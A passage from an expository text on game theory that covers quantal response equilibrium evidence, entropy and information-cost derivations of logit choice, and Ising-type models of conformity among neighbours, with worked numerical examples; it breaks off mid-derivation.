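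A more demanding use of the model is to predict a new experiment with a λ estimated elsewhere. C. Monica Capra and colleagues did this for a pricing game, which Goeree and colleagues describe. Two sellers name prices between 60 and 160, and both end up charging the lower one. The seller who named it sells one unit, and the other sells a smaller quantity α. Undercutting a rival slightly always pays, so the Nash price is 60 for any α below 1. When α was 0.2, prices averaged about 69, and when it was 0.8, they averaged 121. With a λ from an earlier and different experiment, logit QRE predicted 78 and 128. When being undercut costs little, some sellers name higher prices by mistake, which makes higher prices safer for everyone else. Noise therefore moves the whole distribution up instead of only scattering choices around the Nash price. Because no parameter was adjusted to these data, the result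 is stronger evidence than most of the close fits in single games.

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group gains 0.8 if at least one member pays a cost of 0.2. In the Nash equilibrium, each person volunteers less often as the group grows, and the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 12.5% with three people to 22% with twelve. In QRE, each person's probability of volunteering stays above a minimum, about 10% at the estimated λ, so the chance that nobody volunteers eventually falls as the group grows. In an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith, such failures became steadily rarer as group size increased from three to twelve. A steady rise towards the Nash limit would have contradicted QRE at any finite λ. But any model with a minimum probability of volunteering would also have passed this test, so the result is good evidence for noise but weak evidence for the logit form.

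Every test described so far uses only data on actions and assumes that players forecast one another correctly on average. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, tested this assumption directly by having subjects play a family of asymmetric two-player games and state how they expected their opponents to behave. The stated beliefs were biased, and the bias took a different form in each role, even though all subjects had seen the same games. The careless choice measured by a fitted λ therefore likely includes some mistaken expectations.

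## Why entropy enters: the modeller's missing information or the player's cost of thinking

The payoff responsiveness λ measures how noisy choices are but does not explain the noise. Two research programmes obtain the logit formula by adding an entropy term to expected payoff, and they interpret the term differently. David Wolpert treats entropy as a measure of what the modeller does not know about the players. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun treat it as a measure of the time or effort a player needs to work out a better choice. Their account implies that more time to think should make a player's choices less noisy, which Wolpert's derivation gives no particular reason to expect.

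### Estimating strategies from average payoffs

In 2004 Wolpert, in *Information Theory*, applied Jaynes's maximum-entropy rule to games. An observer knows the payoffs of a game and wants to estimate the players' mixed strategies. The players choose separately, so the probability of a joint action a = (a₁, …, a_N) is a product:

σ(a) = σ₁(a₁) × σ₂(a₂) × … × σ_N(a_N).

Wolpert calls this a product distribution. Its entropy H(σ) is the sum of the players' entropies.

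Suppose the observer also knows each player's average payoff εᵢ. Jaynes's rule selects the product distribution with the most entropy among those that match these averages. With one multiplier λᵢ per player, the function to minimise is

L(σ) = Σᵢ λᵢ[εᵢ − E(uᵢ)] − H(σ),

where E(uᵢ) is player i's expected payoff under σ. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

σᵢ(aᵢ) ∝ exp(E[λ₁u₁ + … + λ_N u_N | aᵢ]),

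where ∝ means "is proportional to". This is not a quantal response equilibrium. The probability of an action depends on what it does to everybody's payoff, because the observer's information concerns all the players at once and nothing in it ties a player's choice to that player's own payoff.

To get players who respond to their own payoffs, Wolpert changed the information. For player i, the observer now knows the other players' mixed strategies and player i's average payoff, and only σᵢ is uncertain. The function to minimise becomes

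Lᵢ(σᵢ) = λᵢ[εᵢ − E(uᵢ)] − H(σᵢ), with the solution σᵢ(aᵢ) ∝ exp(λᵢE[uᵢ | aᵢ]).

Doing this for every player gives a set of coupled Gibbs distributions, which is the logit QRE with a separate λ for each player. Dividing Lᵢ by λᵢ and dropping the constant leaves −E(uᵢ) − H(σᵢ)/λᵢ. If energy is minus payoff and temperature is 1/λᵢ, this is expected energy minus temperature times entropy, which physicists call free energy.

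Awkwardly, the derivation assumes that the observer who estimates Row's strategy already knows Column's, and that the observer who estimates Column's already knows Row's. Wolpert acknowledged that the information changes from player to player and offered an alternative, in which the observer knows how rational each player is. A player's rationality is the λ of the logit distribution closest to the player's actual strategy, as measured by the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and positive otherwise. A logit QRE fits this single body of information, but it need not have the most entropy of all the strategies that fit, since one player's departure from logit can make the payoffs of another player's options more equal and so raise the total entropy.

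The link to physics is tightest when all players share one payoff G. If we drop the assumption that they choose separately, maximum entropy gives a Gibbs distribution over joint actions, π(a) = exp(λG(a))/Z. The KL divergence of a product distribution σ from π is

Σ σ ln(σ/π) = −H(σ) − λE(G) + ln Z.

Since ln Z does not depend on σ, the product distribution closest to π is the one with the lowest free energy. Physicists call this distribution a mean-field approximation, because each particle responds to the average behaviour of the others. It discards correlations, which can be large when players strongly want to match one another.

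### A probability for every strategy

An equilibrium concept picks out a few sets of strategies and treats all others as impossible. Wolpert (2018), in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, instead gives every set of mixed strategies σ a probability P(σ), based on what the analyst knows about the game, and bases the starting probabilities on entropy. An analyst who wants a single forecast must decide how to penalise errors. If the penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is the average of σ under P(σ). A different penalty gives a different forecast for the same game, so the "equilibrium" depends partly on the analyst.

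The most probable σ is often close to a logit QRE, and Wolpert derives correction terms for the difference. The approximation typically improves as the number of players grows and can be poor in small games. Most of the laboratory games to which economists have fitted QRE have two players, so this theory supports the use of QRE less well there than in games with many players.

The partners' effort game shows how an analyst's ignorance alone can make rational players look noisy. High effort pays a player more than low effort whenever the other partner chooses high effort with a probability above 40%. Suppose an analyst is certain that both partners are perfectly rational and play one of the two pure Nash equilibria, but doesn't know which. The analyst forecasts a 50% chance that both choose high effort and a 50% chance that both choose low. This forecast correlates their actions, although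 they decide separately. Viewed separately, each partner has a 50% chance of choosing high effort. Because that is above 40%, high effort is the better reply, so each partner appears to make a mistake by choosing low effort half the time.

Wolpert supports using maximum entropy by pointing to the many successful predictions of statistical physics. Those successes are weak evidence for using it in two-player games, which lack the sharp peaks that Jaynes required. The logit formula also assumes that the observer knows only the average payoffs. If the observer also knows the variance of each player's payoff, Wolpert's method gives a different formula, with a squared term in the exponent. Experimenters usually know more than average payoffs, because they have a record of every choice.

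Wolpert also noticed the rival interpretation that one can treat the player as perfectly rational about a payoff that includes a penalty for computing the strategy, because minimising Lᵢ is the same as maximising the average of uᵢ − (1/λᵢ) ln σᵢ(aᵢ).

### Paying to leave a default

Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, made that cost the foundation. A player starts with a default distribution q, which describes the choices the player would make without thinking, and deliberation turns it into a final distribution p. To price the change, they considered the cost of narrowing a set of possibilities down to a subset and assumed three things:

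- The cost depends only on the probability of the subset within the set.
- Narrowing in two stages costs the same in total as narrowing in one.
- Less probable subsets cost more to reach.

If f(x) is the cost of reaching a subset of probability x, the second assumption means that f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). Given the third, the solution must be f(x) = −(1/λ) ln x for some positive λ. Picking out one option in eight therefore costs three times as much as picking out one in two. The average cost of moving from q to p is (1/λ) times the KL divergence of p from q, and the player's objective is

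F(p) = Σ pᵢuᵢ − (1/λ) Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

To find the maximum, define p*ᵢ = qᵢ exp(λuᵢ)/Z, with Z = Σ qⱼ exp(λuⱼ). Taking logarithms gives ln(pᵢ/p*ᵢ) = ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − λuᵢ + ln Z. Averaging this over p and rearranging gives

F(p) = (1/λ) ln Z − (1/λ) Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/p*ᵢ).

The last sum is the KL divergence of p from p*, which is never negative and is zero only when p = p*. So p* is the unique maximiser, and the value of the decision, after paying for the thinking, is

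V = (1/λ) ln Σ qᵢ exp(λuᵢ).

As λ grows, V rises from the average payoff of the default to the payoff of the best option. If the default is uniform, the qᵢ cancel and p* is ordinary logit choice, so logit QRE is the special case in which no player starts with a habit of favouring some options over others.

The formula for V also limits how much payoff a logit player can lose through noise. With n options and a uniform default, Z is at least (1/n) exp(λu_max), where u_max is the best payoff, so V is at least u_max − (ln n)/λ. V is the average payoff minus the cost of thinking, so the average payoff is at least V. A logit player therefore loses at most (ln n)/λ on average compared with a perfect optimiser. With two options this bound is about 0.69/λ, but the loss never exceeds about 0.28/λ.

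### An example with a habit

A customer at a café orders soup 70% of the time, salad 20% and curry 10%. Today the dishes are worth 1, 2 and 3 to this customer.

| | Payoff | Default | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 1, uniform default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 0.700 | 0.353 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| Salad | 2 | 0.200 | 0.274 | 0.089 | 0.245 |
| Curry | 3 | 0.100 | 0.373 | 0.895 | 0.665 |
| Average payoff | | 1.40 | 2.02 | 2.88 | 2.58 |

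At λ = 1 the weights are 0.7e, 0.2e² and 0.1e³, or 1.90, 1.48 and 2.01, which add up to Z = 5.39. Deliberation raises the average payoff from 1.40 to 2.02 and costs 0.34, so V is 1.68. Always ordering the curry would give a payoff of 3, but overcoming the habit would cost ln 10, or 2.30. That leaves 0.70, which is less than the 1.40 the customer gets without deliberating.

A suitable default also solves the red bus problem. If the car has a default of one half and each of two identical buses has one quarter, the car keeps its half when all payoffs are equal. But a default acts exactly like a bonus added to the payoffs, since qᵢ exp(λuᵢ) = exp(λ(uᵢ + (1/λ) ln qᵢ)). If q can be chosen freely, some default will therefore reproduce any choice frequencies in a single game, provided that every option has a positive probability. The model makes testable predictions only if researchers measure the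 default separately or derive it from something else.

Ortega and Braun apply the same formula to beliefs. If q is a belief about the state of the world and λ is negative, V falls below the average payoff, as if the person distrusted the belief. Suppose a bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a box is black, and the box is equally likely to contain 25% or 75% black balls, so the expected payoff is either $25 or $75. At λ = −0.02 per dollar, V is about $44, whether the bet is on black or on white. For a box known to be half black, V is $50. This matches Daniel Ellsberg's finding that many people avoid the box with the unknown mixture whichever colour wins, which no single belief about the mixture can explain. But a negative λ cannot represent an amount of thinking, so λ means something different here.

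Bayes's rule is a special case of the formula. If q is a prior belief, u is the logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis gives to the evidence, and λ is 1, then p* is the updated belief. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) points out that the free energy of decision-making and the one in Bayesian statistics can be mathematically the same but have different interpretations.

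### Searching until time runs out

If thinking takes effort, so does deciding how much to think, and a player who tried to maximise F would face a harder problem than the original one. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) reply in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that the player only looks for a high payoff, runs out of time at an unforeseen moment and takes the option at hand. The player never tries to maximise F, but to an outside observer the choices look like a trade-off between payoff and effort.

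One search procedure produces the formula exactly. The player draws an option at random from the default q, accepts it with probability exp(λ(u − u_max)), and otherwise draws again. On each draw, the chance of drawing and accepting option i is proportional to qᵢ exp(λuᵢ), so the final choice follows p*. In the café example this takes 3.7 draws on average at λ = 1 and 9.0 at λ = 3. When Ortega and colleagues simulated the procedure with a million options, the number of options inspected grew roughly in proportion to λ, while the payoff rose more and more slowly. The player has to know the highest possible payoff in advance, or at least aim for some fixed level.

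Ortega and Braun had earlier proposed a simpler search, in which the player draws m options and keeps the best. If F₀(v) is the chance that one draw is worth v or less, the chance that the best of m is worth v or less is F₀(v)ᵐ. The probability density of ending up with v is then proportional to the density for a single draw times exp((m − 1) ln F₀(v)). This has the logit form, with m − 1 in place of λ and ln F₀(v) in place of the payoff, so only the rank of an option matters. With two equally common options, the best of three draws is the better option 87.5% of the time, whether it is better by a cent or by a hundred dollars.

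They also proved that the gap between best-of-λ search and logit choice shrinks exponentially as λ grows. Both rules almost always pick the best option when λ is large, so the theorem does not establish that the rules agree at the moderate values of λ typical of experiments.

### Choosing what to pay attention to

Economists reached the same formula by studying what people bother to find out. In 2003, Christopher Sims proposed that people ignore much of the available economic news because they can take in only a limited amount of information, and he measured that limit the way Shannon measured the capacity of a communication channel. Hellman and Peretz (2020) report in *A Survey on Entropy and Economic Behaviour* that this theory, called rational inattention, explains a range of observed economic behaviour well.

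In this theory the player does not know the payoffs at the outset, and learning about them reduces the player's net payoff by 1/λ times the mutual information between payoffs and choices. This mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the choice probabilities in each situation from the overall choice probabilities. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that the optimal choices follow p*, with qᵢ equal to the overall probability of choosing option i, so the default q is part of the solution. If the options look alike before the player investigates, q is uniform and the result is ordinary logit.

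Suppose a risky option pays 1 or 0 with equal chances, a safe option pays a known amount, and λ = 2. If the safe option pays 0.5, each option has a default probability of 0.5. If it pays 0.6, the default probability of the risky option falls to 0.31, and the player takes the risky option 50% of the time when it pays 1 and 12% of the time when it pays 0. If the safe option pays more than about 0.72, the player always takes it without checking the risky one, even though the risky one pays more half the time. Logit choice with a fixed positive default never drops an option. The theory also handles the red and blue buses, since two buses that the player knows to be identical together get the default probability that a single bus would have.

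### Randomness as a strategy

Ortega and Lee (2018) showed in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that maximising F is equivalent to playing against an imaginary opponent. After the player chooses p, the opponent subtracts a cost Cᵢ from the payoff of each option but incurs an exponential penalty Σ qᵢ exp(λCᵢ). The opponent's best choice is Cᵢ = (1/λ) ln(pᵢ/(λqᵢ)), which is largest for the options whose probabilities the player has raised most relative to qᵢ. At the solution every option has the same net payoff. In the café example at λ = 1, the costs are −0.68 for soup, 0.32 for salad and 1.32 for curry, and each dish nets 1.68, which is V. Spreading the choice over several options protects the player from costs that the opponent would otherwise concentrate on one. The equivalence is a mathematical identity, so no choice data could favour this interpretation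 over a cost of thinking.

A player might also adopt logit choice on purpose. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study a user who consults several AI models whose makers have their own interests, where the user's payoff is close to a weighted combination of the makers' payoffs. If the user chooses by logit and reports honest estimates to the models, they do almost as well in every equilibrium among the makers as with a perfectly aligned adviser. This result assumes that such an adviser could convey roughly how good each action is, while the corresponding result for a fully strategic user assumes that the adviser could reveal the exact best action. They note that the logit rule can describe either a limitation of the user or a commitment that a strategic user makes to get the more robust guarantee.

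### Two people and a pair of robot handles

Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun (2021), in *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions*, tested QRE without telling players the payoffs. Two players each pushed a robotic handle towards a target bar. The sideways positions of both handles determined how much resistance each player felt, and less resistance meant a higher payoff. The forces followed three versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. All three versions had the same Nash equilibrium, with both handles at the defecting end, and differed only in how much player 1 lost by deviating from it.

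Nash equilibrium therefore predicts no difference between the versions, while QRE predicts that player 1 will deviate more when deviating reduces the payoff less. Eight pairs played each version in blocks of 40 trials, and the analysis used the last 30. Player 1's behaviour shifted as QRE predicts (p < 0.001), and player 2's did not change detectably. The fitted λ was 2.14 for player 1 and 3.04 for player 2.

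Ordinary QRE did not capture the fact that player 1 rarely went all the way to the edge, where the Nash equilibrium lay. The researchers took each player's default, q, from the handle positions at the start of the first trial in each block, before the players had learned the forces. Player 1's starting positions clustered in the centre, and using them as q improved the fit significantly, especially near the edge. Because the researchers measured q rather than fitting it to the final choices, the improvement is good evidence that starting habits affect where play ends up.

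It is weaker evidence for a cost of thinking. People cannot place their hands with perfect precision, and they may avoid the edge of the workspace because it is uncomfortable. The Nash equilibrium is also in a corner, so almost any noise that responds to payoffs would produce the observed shift. Simulated players that learned by trial and error and chose by a softmax rule also showed the shift.

### Reasoning that gets noisier with depth

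Ortega and Braun let λ differ between the steps of a sequence of decisions. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (Evans and Prokopenko, 2021) uses this to model reasoning about other people's reasoning. In the Quantal Hierarchy model, a player has a resource β for the immediate choice, βγ for the next step of reasoning, βγ² for the one after that, and so on, with γ between 0 and 1. When the resource is close to zero, the player falls back on the default. If γ = 1 and the defaults are uniform, the model reduces to the agent QRE that McKelvey and Palfrey used for the centipede game. A lower γ means that players expect others to reason less well than they do.

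In one example, a player asks for a whole-number percentage of a pie, and a "fairness calculator" accepts or rejects the request. Accepting a request for a% earns the calculator 100 − a, and rejecting it earns 50. A player with unlimited β and γ = 0 assumes that the calculator flips a coin, and so asks for 100. With γ = 1, the player expects a perfect calculator and asks for 49. If the player expects a calculator with λ = 0.1, the best request is 39, because a request closer to 50 is too likely to be rejected.

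Evans and Prokopenko compared five models on data from four kinds of game. They split the data in half five times, each time fitting the models to one half and testing them on the other. Two of the models, level-k and cognitive hierarchy, assume that people reason only a limited number of steps ahead but make no mistakes. The table gives each model's average rank by prediction error, where 1 is best.

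| | Quantal Hierarchy | QRE | Cognitive hierarchy | Level-k | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry (5 data sets) | 1.4 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Guessing games (6) | 1.83 | 1.17 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Centipede (2) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Bargaining (11) | 1.27 | 1.73 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Overall | 1.37 | 1.75 | 3.2 | 4.12 | 4.55 |

The second parameter helps most in games where players take turns. In the six-move centipede game it cuts the prediction error from 1.12 to 0.35. In the guessing games, where people try to name a fixed fraction of the average guess, QRE has one parameter fewer and predicts better in five of six data sets. The held-out half always comes from the same game as the fitted half, so the test guards against overfitting but does not show that the fitted β and γ would predict play in a new game.

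The fitted values of β and γ are also poor measures of thinking. In the guessing games, β is 0.05 for game theorists and 0.08 for laboratory subjects, and γ is lower for the theorists too, although they plainly reasoned further. Evans and Prokopenko attribute this to a mixture of skill levels within each group, which their model cannot represent. QRE's λ is higher for the theorists, at 3.02 compared with 1.21 for the laboratory subjects. In the market-entry game, λ rose from about 10 to about 80 as players learned over five blocks, while β went up and down.

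### Does Shannon information measure effort?

Whether the logarithmic information cost matches the player's effort depends on how the player searches. Finding a word in a sorted list of 1,000 takes about ten looks, because each look rules out half of the remaining words, and a list of a million takes about twenty. The logarithmic cost fits this kind of search. In an unsorted pile, finding one particular item by random draws takes about 1,000 draws for 1,000 items and a million for a million items, so the work rises a thousandfold while the information cost only doubles. Ortega and colleagues derive a cost proportional to the logarithm of the expected number of draws. A fixed cost per draw gives a different objective, which Ortega and Braun use in a best-of-m example where each draw costs 0.02 and the optimum is 35 draws.

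Random search also violates the assumption that making a choice in two stages takes the same effort as making it in one. On average, finding a target that makes up an eighth of the possibilities takes eight draws, but a player who can halve the possibilities three times, at two draws each, needs only six.

Hellman and Peretz describe a case where Shannon's measure is exact. A student hears the answers to a long multiple-choice exam and must then sit it, but can remember only enough to pick one of k answer sheets prepared beforehand. With n questions, the best score the student can guarantee depends, for large k, only on (log k)/n, the memory available per question. With four options per question, zero bits per question guarantee 25%, about 0.21 bits guarantee 50%, and 2 bits guarantee 100%. The result relies on spreading memory over many questions, which a person making one decision cannot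 do.

Physics gives little guidance on how large the cost of thinking is. Ortega and Braun motivate their theory with a molecule in a box. Squeezing it into a fraction x of the volume takes work proportional to −ln x. At body temperature, the minimum work for one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is negligible for a brain that uses around 20 joules a second. Ortega and Braun let the conversion factor between information and energy differ between devices, so for people λ still has to be estimated from behaviour.

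### Data that could separate the two explanations

If entropy represents a cost of thinking, then shortening the time available should lower λ and move choices towards the default. Choices far from the default should also take longer. An experimenter could measure the default first, as Lindig-León and colleagues did, and then vary the time limit with the payoffs fixed. Measuring the default would not be enough to decide between the two interpretations, because Wolpert's definition of entropy also allows a non-uniform starting distribution.

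Changing the stakes tests the more specific claim that processing a unit of information always reduces a player's net payoff by the same amount. If it does, λ stays the same when payoffs grow, and choices become less random by a predictable amount. The centipede data contradict this, because a λ fitted to the last move did not fit the first. Wolpert's approach is consistent with that result, but only because it makes no prediction about λ at new stakes.

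If entropy stands for the modeller's ignorance, apparent noise should shrink as the modeller learns more about the players, even if the players don't change. Something like this happened with Ochs's matching pennies data. When Goeree and colleagues allowed for risk aversion, the estimated λ rose steeply, meaning less noise, because part of what had looked like carelessness was risk aversion that the earlier model left out.

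The effort game can test the two explanations directly if many pairs of partners play it repeatedly. If the noise comes from the modeller's missing information, each pair will settle on its own convention and play almost the same way every round, although the pooled data will look random and strongly correlated. If it comes from the players' cost of thinking, the partners in each pair will keep making independent mistakes, however long they play.

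## Conformity among neighbours, modelled on magnetism

In a quantal response equilibrium, each player randomises independently. People who can see what those around them are doing often match their behaviour instead, so their actions become correlated. Physicists have long used the Ising model of a magnet to describe units that align with one another. In 1993 the economist Lawrence Blume applied it to games by having players respond to their neighbours through logit choice.

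### The Ising model

Picture a piece of iron as a grid of tiny magnets, each pointing up (sᵢ = +1) or down (sᵢ = −1). The energy of an arrangement is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ − H Σ sᵢ,

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbours and the second over all units. With J positive, each pair that agrees lowers the energy by J and each pair that disagrees raises it by J. H is an outside magnetic field that favours one direction. The Gibbs distribution then gives every arrangement of the whole grid the probability exp(−E/T)/Z.

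At high temperatures the units point in random directions, but at low temperatures most of them align, making the iron magnetic even without an outside field. Whether this happens depends on which units are neighbours. Ernst Ising solved the model for a chain in 1925 and found no magnetism at any temperature above zero, but a two-dimensional grid does become magnetic when it is cold enough.

Now hold all units fixed except one, and let n be the sum of its neighbours' values. Pointing up has energy −(Jn + H) and pointing down has energy Jn + H, so the unit points up with probability

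1/(1 + exp(−2(Jn + H)/T)).

This is logit choice between two options worth Jn + H and −(Jn + H), with λ = 1/T. Economists had been borrowing from the Ising model since the 1970s, but Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, credit Blume with recognising that Gibbs distributions can be interpreted as logit choice.

### Players who revise one at a time

Blume's players sit on a lattice, and each plays the same two-action game with every neighbour, using one action for all of them. Each player revises this action at random moments, on average once per unit of time, and no two players revise at the same instant. A player who is revising looks at the neighbours' current actions and picks an action by logit choice. The players are myopic, since they ignore that their neighbours will soon revise too.

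Suppose a player gets a payoff of 1 for each neighbour they match and 0 for each they don't. A player with four neighbours, three of whom choose A, gets 3 from A and 1 from B, and at λ = 0.5 chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. Players always have some chance of going against the majority, so play never settles permanently, but the share of time the population spends in each joint arrangement of actions does settle.

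To find these shares, we need the game to be a potential game. This means there is a single function Φ of everyone's actions such that, whenever one player changes action, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the matching game, Φ is the number of neighbouring pairs that match. Matching pennies has no such function. Starting from heads–heads, Column and Row can take turns switching, each gaining 2 every time, and after four switches they are back at heads–heads. Φ would have to rise by 8 over these switches and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

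The second ingredient is detailed balance. Let r(a→b) be the rate at which the population moves from arrangement a to arrangement b. A distribution ρ satisfies detailed balance if, for every a and b,

ρ(a) r(a→b) = ρ(b) r(b→a).

The flow from a to b then equals the flow back, so ρ stays the same over time.

Take two arrangements that differ only in player i's action. Logit choice gives

r(a→b) = exp(λuᵢ(b)) / Σₖ exp(λuᵢ(k)),

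where k runs over i's possible actions while the others stay put. The reverse rate has the same denominator, because the others' actions are the same. The ratio of the two rates is therefore exp(λ(uᵢ(b) − uᵢ(a))), which in a potential game equals exp(λ(Φ(b) − Φ(a))). Detailed balance holds if ρ(b)/ρ(a) has this value for every such pair, and so

ρ(a) = exp(λΦ(a)) / Z.

This is the Gibbs distribution, with −Φ as the energy. It holds exactly for any number of players, and it is the only long-run distribution because every arrangement can be reached from every other.

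Detailed balance also implies that, in the long run, a record of the population's choices should be statistically the same whether read forwards or backwards, which an experimenter could check.

### When there is no potential

The result depends on neighbours influencing each other equally. Blume and Durlauf's *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models* gives an example with three people in a line who each want to match the average of their neighbours. The person in the middle gives each neighbour half the weight, while those at the ends give their only neighbour full weight.

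Suppose all three people start at −1 with no private preference, and let J be the weight on conformity. If an end person switches to +1 and then the middle person does, the switchers' own payoffs change by −2J and 0, in that order. If the middle person switches first and the same end person follows, the changes are −2J and +2J. Both routes lead to the same arrangement, but Φ would have to fall by 2J on the first and not change on the second, so no potential exists unless J is zero.

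In general, a joint Gibbs distribution exists only if the weight i puts on j, multiplied by i's payoff responsiveness, equals the same product for j's weight on i. If the people in the line add up their neighbours' choices instead of averaging them, a potential exists, but people with more neighbours then feel more pressure to conform, which may or may not be realistic. Blume and Durlauf were unimpressed by how much uniformity the joint Gibbs distribution demands. If everyone interacts with everyone and λ is the same for all, it exists only when everyone puts the same weight on conformity. Without a joint Gibbs distribution, the revision process still has a long-run distribution, but it doesn't have this simple formula.

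Blume's players watch a fixed set of neighbours, whereas in *Discrete Choice with Endogenous Peer Selection* (2025), people's recent choices affect whom they pay attention to. In a two-person example, paying more attention to like-minded peers strengthens or weakens coordination, depending on whether people want to match their peers or differ from them.

### The safe convention wins

As λ grows, the distribution exp(λΦ)/Z concentrates on the arrangement with the highest potential, which need not be the one with the highest payoffs. Consider this game:

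| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A–A and B–B are both Nash equilibria, and both players prefer A–A. But B is the safer choice, which game theorists call risk-dominant. Against an opponent who is equally likely to play either, A yields 2 on average and B yields 2.5. A player who abandons A when the other plays A loses 1, and a player who abandons B when the other plays B loses 2, so Φ is 1 for A–A, 2 for B–B and 0 for the mismatches. At λ = 1, two players are at B–B 61% of the time and at A–A 22% of the time. At λ = 5, the shares are 99.3% and 0.7%.

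The bias towards B grows with the population. A hundred players on a grid that wraps around at the edges have 200 neighbouring pairs, so Φ is 400 if everyone plays B and 200 if everyone plays A. At λ = 1, everyone playing B is therefore e²⁰⁰ times as likely as everyone playing A. Players who rarely make mistakes thus spend almost all their time at a convention that gives each of them half the payoff they could have had.

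Other models from the same year replace logit choice with a simpler rule, in which players choose the best reply with a fixed probability and otherwise err, however costly the error. When everyone interacts with everyone, play in these models also settles on the risk-dominant convention as errors become rare. Blume and Durlauf report that when players interact only with neighbours, logit errors and fixed-probability errors can favour different outcomes. On a lattice, errors may not even be necessary. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, found that in symmetric two-by-two coordination games, a random order of revision is enough to bring about the risk-dominant convention among players who always choose a best reply.

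### Two players, two answers

Let two players choose heads or tails, with a payoff of 1 each for matching and 0 otherwise, and set λ = 2. Under one-at-a-time revision, Φ is 1 for the two matching arrangements and 0 for the other two. The probability of a match is

2e²/(2e² + 2) = 0.88.

The number is easy to check, since whoever revised last saw the other's coin and matched it with probability e²/(e² + 1).

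In a QRE, if the other player shows heads with probability p, heads pays p and tails pays 1 − p, so

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2(2p − 1))).

The only solution is p = 0.5, and two independent fifty-fifty coins match half the time.

Both models have the same game, choice rule and λ. In both, each player shows heads half the time, so an experimenter who recorded only individual frequencies couldn't tell them apart. But in the QRE, a mean-field model, each player responds to the other's average play, which here gives no information about which side the other's coin is showing, whereas in the other model each player responds to the coin itself.

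Above λ = 2 the QRE equation gains two more solutions, one leaning to heads and one to tails. At λ = 3 the players match 87% of the time in either of these solutions, compared with 95% in the joint Gibbs distribution. The fifty-fifty solution remains, but at large λ it has no counterpart in the joint distribution, where the players nearly always agree, half the time on heads and half the time on tails.

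QRE suits players who move at the same time without seeing each other's choices, while the joint distribution suits people who can see what others are currently doing. If these situations really differ, neither model is an approximation that the other corrects. Repeated laboratory games fall between the two situations, since players move simultaneously but usually know what happened in the last round.

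### Average opinion

With many people, following the average becomes a much better description. William Brock and Steven Durlauf built a model of this kind for choices such as whether to drop out of school. Each person picks +1 or −1, and everyone knows the average choice m to expect. Choosing +1 is worth m + h and choosing −1 is worth −(m + h), where h is a private bias shared by everybody. With responsiveness β, the probability of +1 is

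P = 1/(1 + exp(−2β(m + h))).

The average choice is P − (1 − P), and this has to equal the m that people expected. Simplifying gives

m = tanh(β(m + h)),

where tanh(x) = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/(eˣ + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Because the weight on conformity is fixed at 1, β measures the strength of conformity relative to noise. Physicists know this as the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet, in which every unit interacts equally with every other. Researchers have since fitted the same equation to groups of AI agents.

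The same behaviour corresponds to λ = 2β, where λ is the logit parameter in the coin game and β is the parameter used here. In the coin game, a match pays 1 and a mismatch pays 0, so the payoff gap between the two actions is m. In the Brock–Durlauf version, the two actions are worth m and −m, so the gap is 2m. For example, λ = 2 in the coin game corresponds to β = 1 here.

When h = 0, one solution is always m = 0, an evenly divided population. The slope of tanh(βm) at zero is β, and the curve bends downwards as m increases from there. If β is at most 1, the curve stays below the line y = m for every positive m, so there is no other solution. If β is above 1, the curve starts out above the line but never exceeds 1, so it must cross the line at some positive m. By symmetry, there is a matching negative solution.

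| β | Average choice m | Share in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 75% |
| 1.5 | ±0.86 | 93% |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 98% |

As β passes 1, a population with no bias goes through a phase transition and a majority forms on one side. Raising β from 1 to 1.1 turns an even split into a three-to-one majority. The parameters do not determine which side wins.

The critical value of β is 1 when everyone responds to everyone. On a large square grid where each person gives four neighbours equal weight, the transition occurs at β = 1.76, and on a circle there is no transition. At β = 2, each person on a large circle agrees with the next one 88% of the time, which produces runs of like-minded people about eight long, but the population stays evenly divided. The mean-field equation gives a 98% majority at that β. Blume and Durlauf note that the local and mean-field descriptions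 converge as each person interacts with more others.

People also differ in their private leanings. If half lean towards +1 and half towards −1, there can be up to five equilibria, and with n different leanings there can be up to 2n + 1.

### Stuck on the wrong side

Suppose β = 2 and everyone has a mild private preference for +1. These are the solutions for several strengths of the bias:

| Bias h | Stable, against the bias | Unstable | Stable, with the bias |
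|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.96 | 0 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | −0.93 | −0.20 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | −0.87 | −0.43 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | none | none | 0.99 |

At h = 0.2 there is an equilibrium in which 94% of people choose −1, although each would choose +1 more often than not if the others were evenly split.

Small disturbances don't dislodge such an equilibrium. If everyone revises about once per unit of time, the average opinion in a large population changes at the rate

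dm/dt = tanh(β(m + h)) − m,

that is, the average of the newly made choices minus the average of the ones they replace. Above the unstable solution opinion drifts up, and below it opinion drifts down. The unstable solution is a tipping point.

The bias needed to remove the wrong-sided equilibrium follows from solving the equation for h:

h = (1/β) artanh(m) − m,

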